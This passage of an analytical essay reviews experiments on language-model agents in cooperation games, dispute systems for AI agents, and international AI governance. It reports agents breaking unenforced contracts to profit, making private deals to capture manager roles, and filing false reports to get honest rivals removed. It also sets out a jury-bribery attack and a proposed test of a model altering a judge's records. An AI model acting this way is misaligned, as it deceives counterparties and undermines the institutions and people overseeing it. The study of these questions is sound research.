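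AI systems good enough to build such a deal may also arrive too late, after one side has gained a decisive lead and no longer needs it. A rival that sees this coming might negotiate sooner or attack. A successful deal would reflect who held power when the parties made it. Leaders whose AI systems were loyal to them personally could divide everything among themselves and make the division permanent.

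Under the deal, the system that held the weapons would still have to judge whether someone had broken the terms, and it would then enforce its own ruling. Anyone who captured the system would control the only court and the only army, and nobody outside would be strong enough to overturn its rulings.

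## What experiments with AI agents show

Nobody has yet asked AI systems to give up weapons, but researchers have tested simpler arrangements on language models that play games for points. A few of these experiments come close to adjudication, but most of those carry out the decision automatically, so they are better evidence about binding agreements than about rulings a loser could ignore.

### Four games and four mechanisms

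In *CoopEval*, the broadest comparison so far, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, only one of which reasons before answering. They told each model to maximise its own points and recorded more than 50,000 decisions.

The models played four games in which each player can gain by cheating, but everyone ends up worse off if all of them cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players earn 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they cheat. If only one cheats, that player earns 3 and the other earns nothing. In the traveller's dilemma, two players name prices from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, and the player who named it also takes $2 from the other, so each wants to undercut the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the return. In the public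 goods game, three players choose whether to pay into a pool that grows by half and is split equally.

Tewolde and colleagues then added four mechanisms. With *repetition*, the same players have an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round. With *reputation*, partners change every round, but each player sees the new partner's last three rounds. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. With *mediation*, players can let a third party choose their moves. With *contracts*, players agree to transfer points depending on what each of them does. For example, a player who cheats while the other cooperates might have to give the other 2 points. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

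In theory, all four mechanisms can work. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the one-off game, such as everyone cheating, then rational players with a mediator or a contract can earn that outcome's payoffs in equilibrium. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation also allow this if the game is likely enough to continue. In this prisoner's dilemma, repetition works if the chance of continuing is at least 50 per cent. The proof relies on players threatening to return to the worse equilibrium if anyone deviates. But universal cheating is still an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the theorem does not predict which outcome the models will reach.

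The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, averaged over the four games. Zero is what they earn if everyone cheats, and 100 per cent is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection for high payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | Not measured |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not measured |
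| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o cheated almost all the time. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated in about half of its choices in three games, but only about a fifth in the public goods game.

Contracts did best in the mixed population, though they did not always divide the gains evenly. On average, Gemini without reasoning earned 114 per cent of the cooperative gain, while Claude earned 56 per cent. A player can earn more than 100 per cent because contracts move points between players. Mediation did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate.

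Repeated play sustained cooperation fairly well between fixed partners, but cooperation fell sharply when partners changed. When a partner had just cheated, models punished it by cheating in 80 to 100 per cent of cases. But they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. A reputation system can hardly work if models trust a partner with a good record less than one with no record. Fuller histories seemed to make things worse, although the margins of error for the two versions overlap.

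### What happens when the best earners spread

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, the more cooperative models were eliminated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that handled the mechanism badly were eliminated, and the rest achieved almost the whole gain from cooperation. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen started as the second-best earner and finished as the second-worst, because it had done well only while weaker players remained.

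This result suggests that competition does not always favour cheats. But the simulation only changed the shares of six fixed models. It did not train them to look for loopholes, and it left out reputation, the mechanism closest to the one used in the law merchant system.

Whether selection favours cooperation can also depend on the starting mix of strategies. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies earned 3.00 points a round against each other and 1.55 against its aggressive ones. The aggressive strategies earned 2.09 against cooperative ones and 1.81 against each other. Cooperative strategies therefore earn more on average until aggressive ones make up about 78 per cent of the population, above which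 selection would favour aggression.

### Why the CoopEval mediator is not a judge

Suppose that Harrow's and Castell's agents play the prisoner's dilemma and can delegate their moves to a mediator whose plan is public. The mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and cheats for the one that delegates if only one does. Harrow's agent then never does worse by delegating than by staying out. If Castell's agent delegates, Harrow's earns 2 by delegating and at most 1 by staying out. If Castell's agent stays out, the mediator cheats for Harrow's agent, which earns it as much as any other choice would.

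The players hand their decisions to this mediator beforehand and cannot take them back, so nobody has to obey an unwelcome ruling. Unlike a judge, the mediator hears no evidence and settles no dispute. The payments under the contracts are also automatic. Both mechanisms resemble the self-executing arrangements described in the last section, so their success is only weak evidence that a model would obey a ruling it could refuse.

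An unenforced ruling, like repetition and reputation, works only through its effect on later dealings. The poor result for reputation is therefore a warning that such rulings may fail too, but it may also be a reason to have a judge. Tewolde and colleagues point out that in a reputation system, every other player has to work out who was right in each past dispute. In the law merchant system, a judge decides this once for everyone. Models that misread a history of moves might do better with a simple list of unpaid judgments, but *CoopEval* did not test this.

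### Do models that reason cooperate less?

An earlier experiment let models choose whether to join a group that allowed penalties. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes seven copies of a model playing 15 rounds of a public goods game. At the start of each round, each agent joined one of two groups, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Members of the sanctioning group could spend a token to take three from another member or to give another member one. Members of the other group could do neither.

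| Player | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning group | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

Three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, contributed less than the four conventional models in the study, and one of them, o1-mini, eventually stopped contributing. One explanation o1-mini gave for its choice was that its group had no way to enforce cooperation and that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

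Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished. People in the 2006 experiment on which this one was based did the reverse. Agents were joining a group that rarely penalised anyone and that they could leave after any round, so the high figures for joining do not show that models will submit to punishment.

The difference between models that reason and those that don't is less clear in later models. In *CoopEval*, Gemini and Qwen cheated in one-off games even without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this is because developers now train all models on text produced by reasoning models. The instructions may also matter, since *CoopEval* told the models to maximise their own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave theirs no goal.

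More recent models also break agreements when they gain by it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol as customers and suppliers under unenforced catering contracts. Each contract ran for 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. The models broke the contract in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role, when their partner was programmed to keep its side as long as they did. The rate was highest for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer, which typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived. The rate was no lower for contracts that were easier to keep.

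Theory predicts that a buyer will withhold the last payment, because the game ends before the supplier can respond. But when the researchers instructed the models not to breach first, or told them that dealings would be repeated, the rate of breaches fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, and the models earned less. The models can evidently keep agreements when told to, but a principal who profits from breaches has little reason to give that instruction.

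### Fines, managers and false reports

A written rule without a penalty may have almost no effect. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of models running firms that sold the same two goods. The firms could collude by each taking over one good. Some pairs had no rules, some had a written ban on collusion in their instructions, and some faced public rules with penalties. Under the public rules, software checked the firms' output against fixed thresholds. It could issue a warning, then take 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally suspend the firm. Each condition had 90 runs.

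| | Average collusion, from 0 to 4 | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.1 | 50% |
| Written ban | 3.0 | 44% |
| Public rules with penalties | 1.8 | 6% |

The improvement appeared for all six pairings of models. However, the researchers measured collusion by concentration and specialisation, the same two things the software looked for. A firm that learned to keep prices high in another way, without triggering the alarm, would have scored well. Profits fell by 16 per cent, which suggests that competition increased, but the fines may explain part of the fall.

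The penalties also deterred firms far less than the law merchant does in theory, where nobody cheats and the judge has no cases. The software took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. It collected every fine automatically. If payment had been voluntary, the system would have depended on firms choosing to pay hundreds of times.

In other experiments, one of the players imposes the penalties. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gave one agent in a group of five the job of manager. After each round of a public goods game, the manager saw what everyone had contributed and could punish or reward them. Grok 3 contributed something in 16 per cent of its choices without a manager and 100 per cent with one. Qwen Plus's rate rose from 0 to between 56 and 76 per cent, but the model kept breaking promises.

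These figures overstate the manager's effect, because the groups with a manager could also talk and the comparison groups could not. In a separate test without managers, talking alone raised Grok's cooperation rate from 4.5 to 95 per cent and brought Qwen's to 62 per cent. The mixed groups allow a fairer comparison because all of them could talk. When the researchers removed the manager, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen, but by only half a point in the one mix without it.

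The managers were also open to capture. When the job was paid, every model except GPT-4o made private deals to win or keep it. Single-model groups never voted a manager out in 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in only 8.3 per cent of elections. A court whose judges are drawn from the parties could have the same problems.

Agents can also abuse a complaint system. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report one another for breaking rules and removed any agent that was reported. Half of the agents ran on a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the game. In simulated social media marketing and in a contest between chatbots, these agents filed false reports against competitors, and honest agents were removed almost as fast as dishonest ones.

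In a simulated fishery, the same kind of agent reported mostly real offenders. An agent gets more fish by removing a rival that overfishes, whereas a marketing agent gains from removing any rival, honest or not. Ye and Steinhardt got better results by tracking how reliable each agent's reports were and increasing the penalty for repeated false ones. Their best method removed half as many honest agents as the simple rule while catching the same share of dishonest ones. An AI court would need a similar method if complaints were very easy to file.

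### When a third party applies the agreement

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) uses a board game that includes something much closer to a judge. Two copies of a model cross a board of red and blue squares, using a chip of the matching colour for each move. Each player starts with chips of only one playable colour, so on many boards both need help. They can promise to use their own chips for each other's moves. Without a contract, players left an average of 32 per cent of these promises unfulfilled, with rates ranging from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B.

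In one version, the players first negotiate an agreement in ordinary language. Whenever a player tries to move, a separate model reads the whole negotiation and decides whether the agreement covers that move. If it does, the move automatically uses the other player's chip. In another version, software turns the agreement into code before play begins.

On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61 per cent of games without a contract, 79 per cent with a coded contract and 46 per cent with the judge. Players with an agreement in ordinary language seem to have relied on it too heavily. It usually covered too few squares, yet they made about half as many further deals as players with a coded contract. Bad rulings do not seem to be the reason, since the researchers found the judge highly accurate.

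On boards where only one player needed help, coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 per cent and did not significantly change the stronger player's. This fits the earlier argument that a strong party will want something in return for accepting a judge. But the stronger player's only advantage here was that it could complete its route without help. It could not take back a chip that the contract had awarded.

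In some simulations, a judge rules after the harm is done. *Law in Silico* (2025) simulates a society of language models in which a judge agent reads a plaintiff's complaint, identifies the applicable law and calculates compensation and a penalty. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) studied how often such a tribunal gets the facts right. In their simulated mining settlement, saboteurs cut a mine's supports at night, and the mine collapses days later. A tribunal then uses inspections and the inhabitants' beliefs to decide what happened.

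At first, the tribunal blamed an innocent party in 44 of 107 sabotage cases and correctly identified sabotage in 35. The researchers then changed one rule of evidence to require that each warning about a support also record the support's previous condition. A support that had suddenly become dangerous was now inspected closely, which could reveal tool marks. False accusations fell to 4 and correct findings rose to 75, while the number of unexplained cases stayed at 28.

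The inhabitants in that part of the study followed fixed programs, so the tribunal's improvement did not come from more capable agents. This supports the earlier conclusion that better records can help a tribunal more than a smarter judge. In another part, Marsden and colleagues used a language model to control the inhabitants, but they say they did not test a capable agent that was trying to get around the institution.

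### The missing experiment

All these games were played for points, and they were short. A repeated game in *CoopEval* lasted five rounds on average, and most of the others ran for between 11 and 20. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma partly because their training data contains so much about it. Software enforced the contracts and fines faithfully. No player could seize the software's records, ignore a fine or become strong enough to stop needing the others, but a court for powerful AI systems would have to deal with all three possibilities.

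A better test would begin by having language models play the law merchant's game. Suppose honest trade earns each partner 1 point, cheating an honest partner earns 3, and a player loses 0.1 points for looking up a partner's record. The judge awards damages of 3 points, which the loser can refuse to pay. After each round, there is a 90 per cent chance of another. Players could still trade with someone who had refused to pay, so the experiment would show whether they maintain a boycott.

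One player would then grow stronger. In each round it would have some chance, known to everyone, of gaining a private income that made trade worthless to it. If the judge is accurate, the law merchant condition predicts that this player will pay the 3 points if the chance is below about 14.5 per cent per round and refuse if it is higher. Its partners should anticipate the refusal and stop trusting it before it becomes independent.

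The judge should also make mistakes, at rates like those researchers have measured for AI judges. Researchers could then compare how often losers pay when the ruling is right and when they know it is wrong. Two further conditions would help explain the results. In one, software would collect the damages automatically. In the other, a coin toss would replace the judge, much as a spinner did in McAdams and Nadler's experiment, to separate the effect of a judgment from the effect of any public signal.

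A court that works leaves few losers to study, so researchers could start some games with a player who already owes damages. They would need about 80 such players in each condition to distinguish reliably between payment rates of 60 and 80 per cent, far fewer than the number of decisions in *CoopEval*.

If the stronger player kept paying even when refusing would earn it more, its training might have given it some respect for rulings, or it might only have miscalculated. The researchers could then train it further to earn as many points as possible, let it search for ways to alter the judge's records, and see whether it still paid.

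## Dispute systems being built for AI agents, developers and states

Companies are already building dispute systems for AI agents, most of which handle commercial claims. Some hold the disputed money from the start and others rely on national courts to collect it, so none depends on a powerful loser choosing to pay.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private body that administers arbitrations, offers an AI arbitrator and helps run the Legal Context Protocol, a standard for recording what agents agreed. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, has shown developers how to hold payments for agents' work in escrow on its Arc blockchain. It also plans a system of AI and human arbitrators. Kleros, an older service, sends disputes to paid jurors drawn at random online.

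| System | Who consents | Who decides | Appeal | Who makes the loser pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA's AI arbitrator | Both parties, before or after the dispute arises | A person, working from an AI draft | None, only clerical corrections | National courts |
| Legal Context Protocol | Parties whose agents accept the terms | Whoever the terms name | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms |
| Escrow on Arc | Client and provider, job by job | An evaluator whom the client names | None in the basic version | A program that holds the payment |
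| Circle's planned system | No details yet | AI jurors or arbitrators alongside people | No details yet | Probably a program that holds the payment |
| Kleros | Parties that name it in their contract | Jurors drawn at random | Yes, to larger juries | A program, or a company that has agreed to comply |

### Proving what two agents agreed

An agent that buys a service may accept terms that no person has read. American law already allows contracts formed this way, so the harder question is often what the terms were. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* (June 2026) describes a way to prove what was agreed. The buyer's agent retrieves the terms, checks them against a cryptographic fingerprint and pays. The fingerprint goes into the payment record, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If they later disagree about the wording, either side can recalculate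 the fingerprint from its own copy and compare it with the one in the payment record.

The terms can include a dispute clause. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* has fields for the method of settling disputes, the jurisdiction, a filing contact and the clause's text. With such a clause, Harrow and Castell would have had an arbitrator before they quarrelled. The record would prove that their contract specified ninety days, but not which transfer started that period or whether Castell misused the data.

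The AAA says the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable". *Level 4* lets users choose among arbitration, escrow, reputation systems and other methods. For large numbers of small deals, it suggests checking delivery before or around the time of payment, because a dispute afterwards would cost more than it was worth.

### An AI draft and a human signature

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator is too slow and expensive for most deals between agents. Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), a claimant pays $2,500 to file. A claimant with a 60 per cent chance of winning would need a claim of more than about $4,200 to recover that fee on average, unless the award makes the loser pay it. If each side uses all the time the rules allow, a simple case takes at least nine weeks.

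In the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitration system, the two parties submit documents and check the AI's summaries of them. The AI picks a human arbitrator from the association's list and drafts an award, which the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite. The association's page for prospective users, *AI Arbitrator*, says that a person always decides the outcome. But the rules call the AI's contribution a "preliminary decision", and an arbitrator who starts from a finished draft may defer to it. The parties never see the draft or the AI's analysis of the main issues, so they cannot point out mistakes in either before the award is final.

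Both sides must agree to use the tool. If a respondent refuses but has already agreed to AAA arbitration, the case goes to an ordinary AAA arbitrator. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had issued no award by March 2026, partly because both sides must consent. The AAA advertises savings of 35 to 45 per cent in cost and 20 to 25 per cent in time, but the tool's record is too short to show much about the quality of its decisions.

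### When the client is also the judge

Escrow suits small jobs better, because the client deposits the payment upfront. In an example from Arc (2026), a client hires an AI agent to review a market brief for five digital dollars. As in Virtuals Protocol's ACP, a program holds the payment until an evaluator named by the client accepts or rejects the work, or until a deadline passes.

In this example, the client is willing to act as the evaluator, so it could receive a good report, reject it and get its money back. A neutral evaluator would be an improvement, but the client could still claim a refund if nobody had decided by the deadline. A dishonest client would therefore only have to bribe the evaluator to delay.

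Circle's planned system might fix some of this. Jeremy Allaire said in an interview published in October 2026 that AI and human jurors or arbitrators would review disputed work before a decision on payment (EconoTimes, *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes*). The system would also use staking, which usually means that participants put up deposits they can lose. Allaire did not present the system as available. In November, Circle was still working on a related set of services for agents on Arc, including identity checks and activity records (EconoTimes, *Circle Launches Managed Payments and Expands AI Agent Marketplace*).

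IETF's *ADRP* (2026), a technical proposal from September 2026, lets an agent flag a problem, but the flag expires unless the agent's principal confirms it. Only the principal can file a binding dispute, and must pay a fee to do so. This would stop a faulty agent from filing thousands of claims that nobody wanted. The escrow then releases, refunds or splits the money according to an arbitrator's signed ruling. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit and which has no official standing.

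### Juries of strangers

Kleros uses game theory to encourage its jurors to decide correctly. Jurors deposit tokens, and those who vote with the majority gain at the expense of those who don't. The scheme draws on Schelling's idea of focal points. If the jurors cannot talk to one another, each should expect the others to choose the honest answer. But the scheme rewards voting with the majority even when the majority is wrong, so a juror who thinks the evidence favours the client but expects most others to favour the provider does better by voting for the provider.

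It is also vulnerable to an unusual bribe known as a *p + epsilon attack*. Suppose each juror earns 3 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. A cheat promises 4 to any juror who votes for the cheat and ends up in the minority.

| Juror's vote | Most others vote for the victim | Most others vote for the cheat |
|---|---|---|
| For the victim | 3 | 0 |
| For the cheat, without the promise | 0 | 3 |
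| For the cheat, with the promise | 4 | 3 |

The promise means a juror earns more by voting for the cheat, however the others vote. If all the jurors reason this way, the cheat wins and pays nothing, because no juror is in the minority.

Appeals make the attack harder. Kleros roughly doubles the jury at each appeal, from 3 jurors to 7 and then 15, and the cheat must persuade every new jury. But the most the cheat could owe rises only from 4 to 12 and then 28, because jurors who vote for the cheat lose only when they are a minority, which means at most 1 of 3, 3 of 7 or 7 of 15. Human jurors may refuse the bribe out of honesty, or because they doubt the cheat would pay. AI jurors told to maximise their earnings would have less reason to refuse if a program guaranteed the payment.

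By November 2020, Kleros jurors had decided almost 500 disputes and earned about $123,000 in fees, or roughly $250 a case. More recently, the Latin American cryptocurrency exchange Lemon has sent Kleros some customers' complaints about failed transfers and unauthorised withdrawals. Lemon runs the customers' accounts, so a customer who wins probably still relies on the company to pay.

In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, three members of Kleros gave 99 of Lemon's cases to AI models. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, with Claude closer to what the human jurors had decided. The next version of Claude decided 11 cases differently from its predecessor, ten of them in the company's favour, so customers won five. Nobody knows which decisions were right, but a company that could choose the version of Claude in its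 standard contract would have an obvious reason to pick the newer one.

The article recommends panels of several models, but a panel would not have restored the balance in this case. Based on the published figures, a majority of these three models would have ruled for the customer in four to seven cases, at most half as many as Opus 4.7 did alone.

### Why commercial awards rest on national courts

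The AAA cannot seize money itself, so the value of its international awards depends on the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty that requires national courts to enforce arbitration awards made in other countries. Legal Context Protocol's *Reference Implementation* says that AAA awards are enforceable under the treaty in more than 170 countries. If Castell refused to pay Harrow two million dollars, Harrow could take the award to a court wherever Castell had property. The court would not rehear the dispute and could refuse to enforce the award only on narrow grounds, such as an invalid arbitration agreement, a serious breach of the agreed procedure or a conflict with public policy.

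Many losers pay before a court gets involved, which can make arbitration look as if it runs on goodwill. Let A be the award, k the extra interest and legal fees that a loser faces in court, and q the probability that a court collects. A loser who cares only about money pays voluntarily if

A ≤ q(A + k), or q ≥ A/(A + k).

With an award of $2 million and extra costs of $200,000, the threshold is about 91 per cent.

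| Chance that a court collects | Average cost of refusing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $2.09 million | Pay |
| 50% | $1.10 million | Refuse |
| 0 | Nothing | Refuse |

Companies in the first row could pay every award voluntarily without having any respect for arbitrators. The success of commercial arbitration is therefore weak evidence that a powerful party, as in the last row, would pay. Such a party would pay only if it had another reason, such as future trade worth more than the award.

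The same courts also protect losing parties from bad awards. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court set aside an award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* because the arbitrator had relied on sources that AI had apparently invented. A care provider had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority. Their agreement required written notice of a dispute within 90 days, but the notice came nearly three years after the authority's final refusal to pay, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim.

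The provider and its association first argued that the 90-day limit was unlawful. The judge rejected this and added that a legal mistake would not have been enough to cancel the award anyway, since even a "legally tenuous" decision can stand. Their second argument succeeded. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that the invented cases and scholarly works were central to the arbitrator's reasoning and that he had failed to check them. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) reports that the court found he had "delegated part of his decision-making power". The court told the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days, and that person might reach the same result from real sources.

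The court objected that the parties had chosen one decision-maker and, in part, received another, but it did not ban arbitrators from using AI. The AAA's rules reduce this problem because both sides agree to an AI draft and a person must finalise it. But the judge also stressed that people often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to write down their reasons. An arbitrator who only edits an AI's reasons may not notice such a mistake. Lawyers disagree about how much automation American arbitration law allows, as Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports.

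A court that could not make a powerful party pay would also struggle to make it return what it had won through a defective award.

### What legal scholars would build

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, argues that governments need legal infrastructure for AI as well as rules about what it may do. Hadfield proposes registers of the most advanced models and of autonomous agents, so that the authorities know what exists and who is responsible for it. Hadfield also favours *regulatory markets*, in which governments set the required outcomes and license private companies to regulate AI developers, and each developer must buy the services of one of them.

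The registers would let courts find a defendant, and competing regulators might keep up with the technology better than legislatures do. The plan depends on a government being able to keep unregistered agents and unregulated developers out of its market. The private regulators would also need close supervision, since developers would prefer to hire lenient ones, just as frequent litigants prefer friendly arbitrators.

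Hadfield's earlier work with Barry Weingast, who also helped create the law merchant model, applies more directly to courts that can't use force. They ask how ordinary people can punish wrongdoing together when no official will do it. Suppose a developer gains 10 by breaking a promise and loses 3 for each customer who leaves. At least four customers must leave to deter it. A customer who leaves alone gives up a useful product without deterring the developer, and customers may disagree about whether it did anything wrong.

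A public body that classifies conduct as acceptable or wrongful can solve this problem, because customers can all act on the same verdict. Hadfield and Weingast argue that people will support such a body only if its judgments are public, clear, stable and impartial, and if it will consider their own circumstances. A shared verdict helps fill the gap in the law merchant model, where a record of unpaid judgments deters nobody unless traders expect one another to act on it. But a verdict deters a breach only if the customers who act on it are strong enough together. If the developer's product were so valuable that no more than three customers would ever leave, even a perfectly fair court could not deter the breach.

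Noam Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* considers AI systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. Kolt expects the law to try to control what these systems do, and expects the systems to use contracts and courts to deal with people and with one another. They may also write, interpret and enforce the law. Using contracts gives AI systems a reason to keep courts working, because an agent that wants others to honour contracts benefits from a judge. But this protects people only if the systems need the courts that people use. If AI systems make and enforce law, they could stop needing those courts, since they might prefer their own judges and rules. It would also be harder to justify legal authority by its human origins.

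*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, the proposal for agent economies with a judicial branch, starts with the problem that agents plan, carry out and assess their own work. Giving these jobs to different agents prevents any of them from judging its own work. That would improve on the Arc example, in which the client can evaluate the work it has to pay for. The separation depends on whoever runs the platform, because an operator that can replace the judges controls all the branches. It is also weaker if the agents in every branch are copies of one model. This kind of court could work well inside a company or marketplace, but independent powers would first have to agree on who runs the platform.

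### Could one AI laboratory take another to court?

Rival laboratories have made few promises to one another that a judge could apply. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI publicly promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project was safety-conscious, shared OpenAI's values and was close to building highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most work. The charter said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

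Applying the promise requires many judgments, including whose values match and how likely success is. The charter named no judge and left the details to later agreements. A rival also could not easily sue over the promise, because a public statement of principles is not normally a contract.

Without a contract, a developer could still take a narrow kind of safety dispute to a national court. American law lets a company sue a competitor whose false advertising costs it business. If one developer falsely advertised that its model had passed certain safety tests, a rival could sue and try to show that it had lost customers as a result. The court would judge the advertisement, not whether the model was safe to release. Rivals could not bring such a case against a developer that had said nothing about safety.

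A contract would give a judge more specific terms to enforce. Two laboratories could promise to run specified tests before each release, admit a neutral inspector and send disputes to arbitration. They would not need a new institution, because JAMS, another private arbitration provider, already offers binding arbitration and an optional appeal under its *Artificial Intelligence Disputes Clause and Rules*. Arbitrators could order a developer to delay a release, and a national court could turn the award into a judgment and punish the developer for ignoring it.

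Damages are hard to calculate if a dangerous release has not yet hurt anyone, so the laboratories' contract should fix a payment or name the steps an arbitrator can order. It should also require a ruling within days, since a release may be impossible to undo. An agreement between rivals to hold back products can look like a cartel under competition law, so the laboratories would probably need their governments' approval.

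Even then, the arrangement would hold only while courts could control both laboratories. If a government decided that it needed one laboratory's next model for national security, it could stop its courts from enforcing the award. If the laboratories were in different countries, either government could do this.

### The United States and China

Existing international agreements on AI give judges little or no role. Under the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, states that disagree about the convention must try to settle the dispute through negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice, including the conference of the convention's members. A state can refuse every proposed method, so in effect the members have only agreed to keep talking. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their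 national security. The United States signed it in 2024, but China did not take part in negotiating it.

In 2025 the United Nations decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, but neither is meant to hear disputes. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a political statement, with no way to decide whether either side had broken it.

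People who want a stronger institution often suggest an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The IAEA's founding statute sends unsettled disputes about its meaning to the International Court of Justice, unless the parties choose another method. When inspectors find that a state has broken its obligations, however, the agency's board reports the state to the UN Security Council. An AI agency with the same rules could report a weak state to the Council, but the United States and China could each veto action against itself.

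The Chemical Weapons Convention is more cautious. Its members can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice only by mutual consent.

A different plan would punish states through trade. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries meeting its standards for civilian AI. Members would ban imports made with AI from uncertified countries. Refusing certification would work much like a law merchant's record of an unpaid judgment, with countries in place of traders. The plan would avoid the Security Council's veto, but importers would have to be willing to give up the goods, so the penalty would be weakest against a country whose AI they could not do without.

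No court today could hear a complaint by the United States that China had trained a dangerous AI system, or a similar complaint by China against the United States, without the defendant's agreement. Neither country accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. A treaty clause could give the Court power over a particular subject, but both countries have often opted out of such clauses. The Genocide Convention, for example, has a clause that sends disputes to the Court, but China rejected it and the United States requires its specific consent to each case.

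The United States and China both belong to the World Trade Organization, which can hear disputes about trade in chips but has no rules on AI safety. China complained there in December 2022 about American export limits on advanced chips. The United States answered that the organization was not the right place to discuss national security. If China won such a case before a panel, the United States could still appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

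The two governments could sign an agreement at any time to submit a single dispute to the International Court of Justice, or to arbitrators they choose, and ask the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague to administer the arbitration. Posner and Yoo found that states complied best in cases submitted this way, but both sides already wanted to settle those disputes. A case about a secret training run would also require at least one government to show its military computing records to outsiders.

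Nuclear rivals have usually preferred a private committee without a judge. The 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on missile defences relied on a joint commission, where officials from each side could raise suspicions and clarify ambiguous rules. The commission could resolve only what both sides were willing to agree on. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in a place where the United States believed the treaty forbade it. The Soviet government denied a breach for years and admitted it in 1989, after its leadership had changed and relations between the two countries had improved. The radar was still unfinished, so the Soviet Union could correct the breach by dismantling it, whereas an AI training run would have finished years before the admission.
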